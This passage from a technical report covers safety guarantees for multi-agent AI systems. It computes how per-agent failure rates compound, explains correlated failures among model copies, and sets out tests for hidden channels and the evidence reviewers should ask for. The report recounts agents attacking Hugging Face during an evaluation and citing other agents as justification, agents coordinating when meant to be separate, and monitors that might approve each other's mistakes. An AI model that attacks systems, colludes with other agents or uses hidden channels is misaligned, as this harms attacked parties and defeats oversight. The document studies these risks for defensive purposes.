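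A direct test would give two agents the joint goal from the database example and then give one of them a reason to abandon it. For example, that agent's owner might tell it that the firm will lose a customer unless the firm's copy is updated tonight. The test should measure how often the agent updates out of turn with and without this pressure.

### How small failure rates accumulate

If each of *n* agents independently follows the assumed reasoning with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 99%, this is about 82% for 20 agents and 37% for 100. *GENSTRAT* gives a range of 87% to 95% for most other frontier models on hard games, and at those rates the probability for 20 agents is about 6% to 36%.

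Repeated decisions make a deviation more likely, just as extra agents do. If two database agents each follow their instructions on 99% of nights, the chance that neither deviates for a year is less than 0.1%.

As long as the guarantee's other assumptions hold, these figures are a floor on safety. The group is safe whenever everyone follows the assumed reasoning, but it may also be safe when someone doesn't. In the auction run by Albayaydh and Zhao, one model almost never bid its exact value, yet the item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial. The true level of safety depends on how many deviations the group can tolerate:

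| Deviations the group can tolerate | Safe with 20 agents | Safe with 100 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| Any one | 98.3% | 73.6% |
| Any two | 99.9% | 92.1% |

With 100 agents, each would have to be about 99.99% reliable for all of them to follow the assumed reasoning 99% of the time. Showing that an agent is this reliable, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. After 30 perfect trials, as in the auction, an agent's true reliability could still be as low as about 90%. At that rate, all 20 agents would follow the assumed reasoning only about 14% of the time.

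### Why copies of one model fail together

These calculations assume that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose 20 copies all make the same mistake in the same 1% of situations. All 20 then follow the assumed reasoning 99% of the time instead of 82%, but when one fails, the other 19 fail too. A group that can tolerate two deviations would be unsafe 1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

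Redundancy loses most of its value in the same way. Suppose both database agents have instructions to stay online, and each disobeys on 1% of nights. Both copies go down on one night in 10,000 if the agents disobey independently, but on one night in 100 if they always disobey together.

A weaker floor, 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), holds however the failures are related. If each agent is 99% reliable, this floor is 80% for 20 agents and zero for 100.

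Anderson argues that recent incidents make shared failures more worrying. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and some justified continuing by saying that other agents were doing the same. Anderson says such behaviour could spread from one agent to another, or come from something in a shared environment that affects many agents at once. A shared environment could affect even agents that never communicate, such as two database agents that read the same misleading status page.

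For that reason, Anderson recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family. This conflicts with the coordination results, where models from the same family did better. A sensible compromise is probably for the firms to coordinate through a written convention, so that they can choose different models and reduce the risk of shared failures.

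### Testing the separation itself

Many of these tests also assume that the agents are separate. That assumption was wrong in the July incident, when, as Anderson recounts, OpenAI's agents coordinated in an evaluation where they were meant to work independently. Anderson also writes that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating with other agents across evaluation runs.

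The July incident shows that an operator's belief in separation is not enough evidence for a guarantee that depends on it. We can't infer from the incident how often separation fails in ordinary deployments, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the evaluations that led to it.

A tester can use the database game to check whether agents are separate, by giving two copies of a model identical instructions, with nothing to tell them apart, and asking them to choose different actions. If the copies are separate, they should succeed no more than half the time on average. If they succeed in 70 games out of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests, they have either a channel or some unnoticed cue. A result near half doesn't prove separation, because the agents may have a channel that they didn't use in the test.

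Whether hidden communication matters depends on what the guarantee relies on:

| What the guarantee relies on | If agents can communicate secretly |
| --- | --- |
| Enforced rules under which every permitted combination is safe | It still holds |
| A coalition plan that works whatever outsiders do | It still holds if outsiders talk, but may fail if a member joins them |
| Each agent avoiding choices that cost it money | It may fail if agents can reward or punish each other later |
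| An equilibrium from which no single agent gains by deviating | It may fail if a group gains by deviating together |
| One agent checking another's work | It may fail if they agree to approve each other's mistakes |
| Agents failing independently | It may fail because mistakes can spread |

Enforced rules still hold when agents communicate, because they don't depend on the agents' reasons for choosing. If a shield blocks agent 2 from taking its copy offline, the two agents can't cause a double outage, however many messages they exchange. A rule that exists only in an agent's instructions doesn't give this protection, because another agent may persuade it to ignore those instructions. A shield that the agents can switch off by working together doesn't give it either.

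For agents with separate goals, *Who Observes Whom* (2026) shows that the right prediction of their behavior depends on which agents observe which others. The prediction is a Nash equilibrium if every agent observes every other, but if none does, it widens to include any choice an agent could justify by some reasonable belief about the others. A guarantee that passes the dominance test covers both cases. Both predictions assume that each agent chooses for itself, however, so a reviewer has to test for collusion separately.

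Extra communication can also help agents that share a goal, such as the two database agents. It is most dangerous when the designer separated the agents so that one could check another or to keep them from acting together against their owners.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The evidence should come from the agents that the firms will run, with the same model versions, instructions and tools. Each firm should report the number of trials as well as the success rate. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000.

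| Assumption | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Agents avoid dominated choices | Results on the actual game, with names and order shuffled, including choices that are worse in only one case |
| Agents complete enough rounds | The number of rounds required, and results on unfamiliar games that need at least that many |
| Agents settle on the same plan | Success rates for the exact pairing of models and, if they must act differently, the cue that tells each one its role |
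| Agents keep to the shared goal | Runs in which one agent's owner would gain from a departure, including runs with a known end date and with more agents |
| Agents know the state | Runs in which one agent receives an outdated or false reading, and proof that the agents don't all rely on one source |
| Agents fail independently | Counts of how often several agents fail at once, and a list of the models, instructions and data they share |
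| Agents are separate | A search for hidden channels by someone other than the operator, and results from games that separate agents should often fail |
| Rules are enforced | Records of agents attempting forbidden actions, alone and together, and proof that none of them can change or disable the shield |
| The results still apply | The version of every component tested, and a commitment to repeat the tests when any of them changes |
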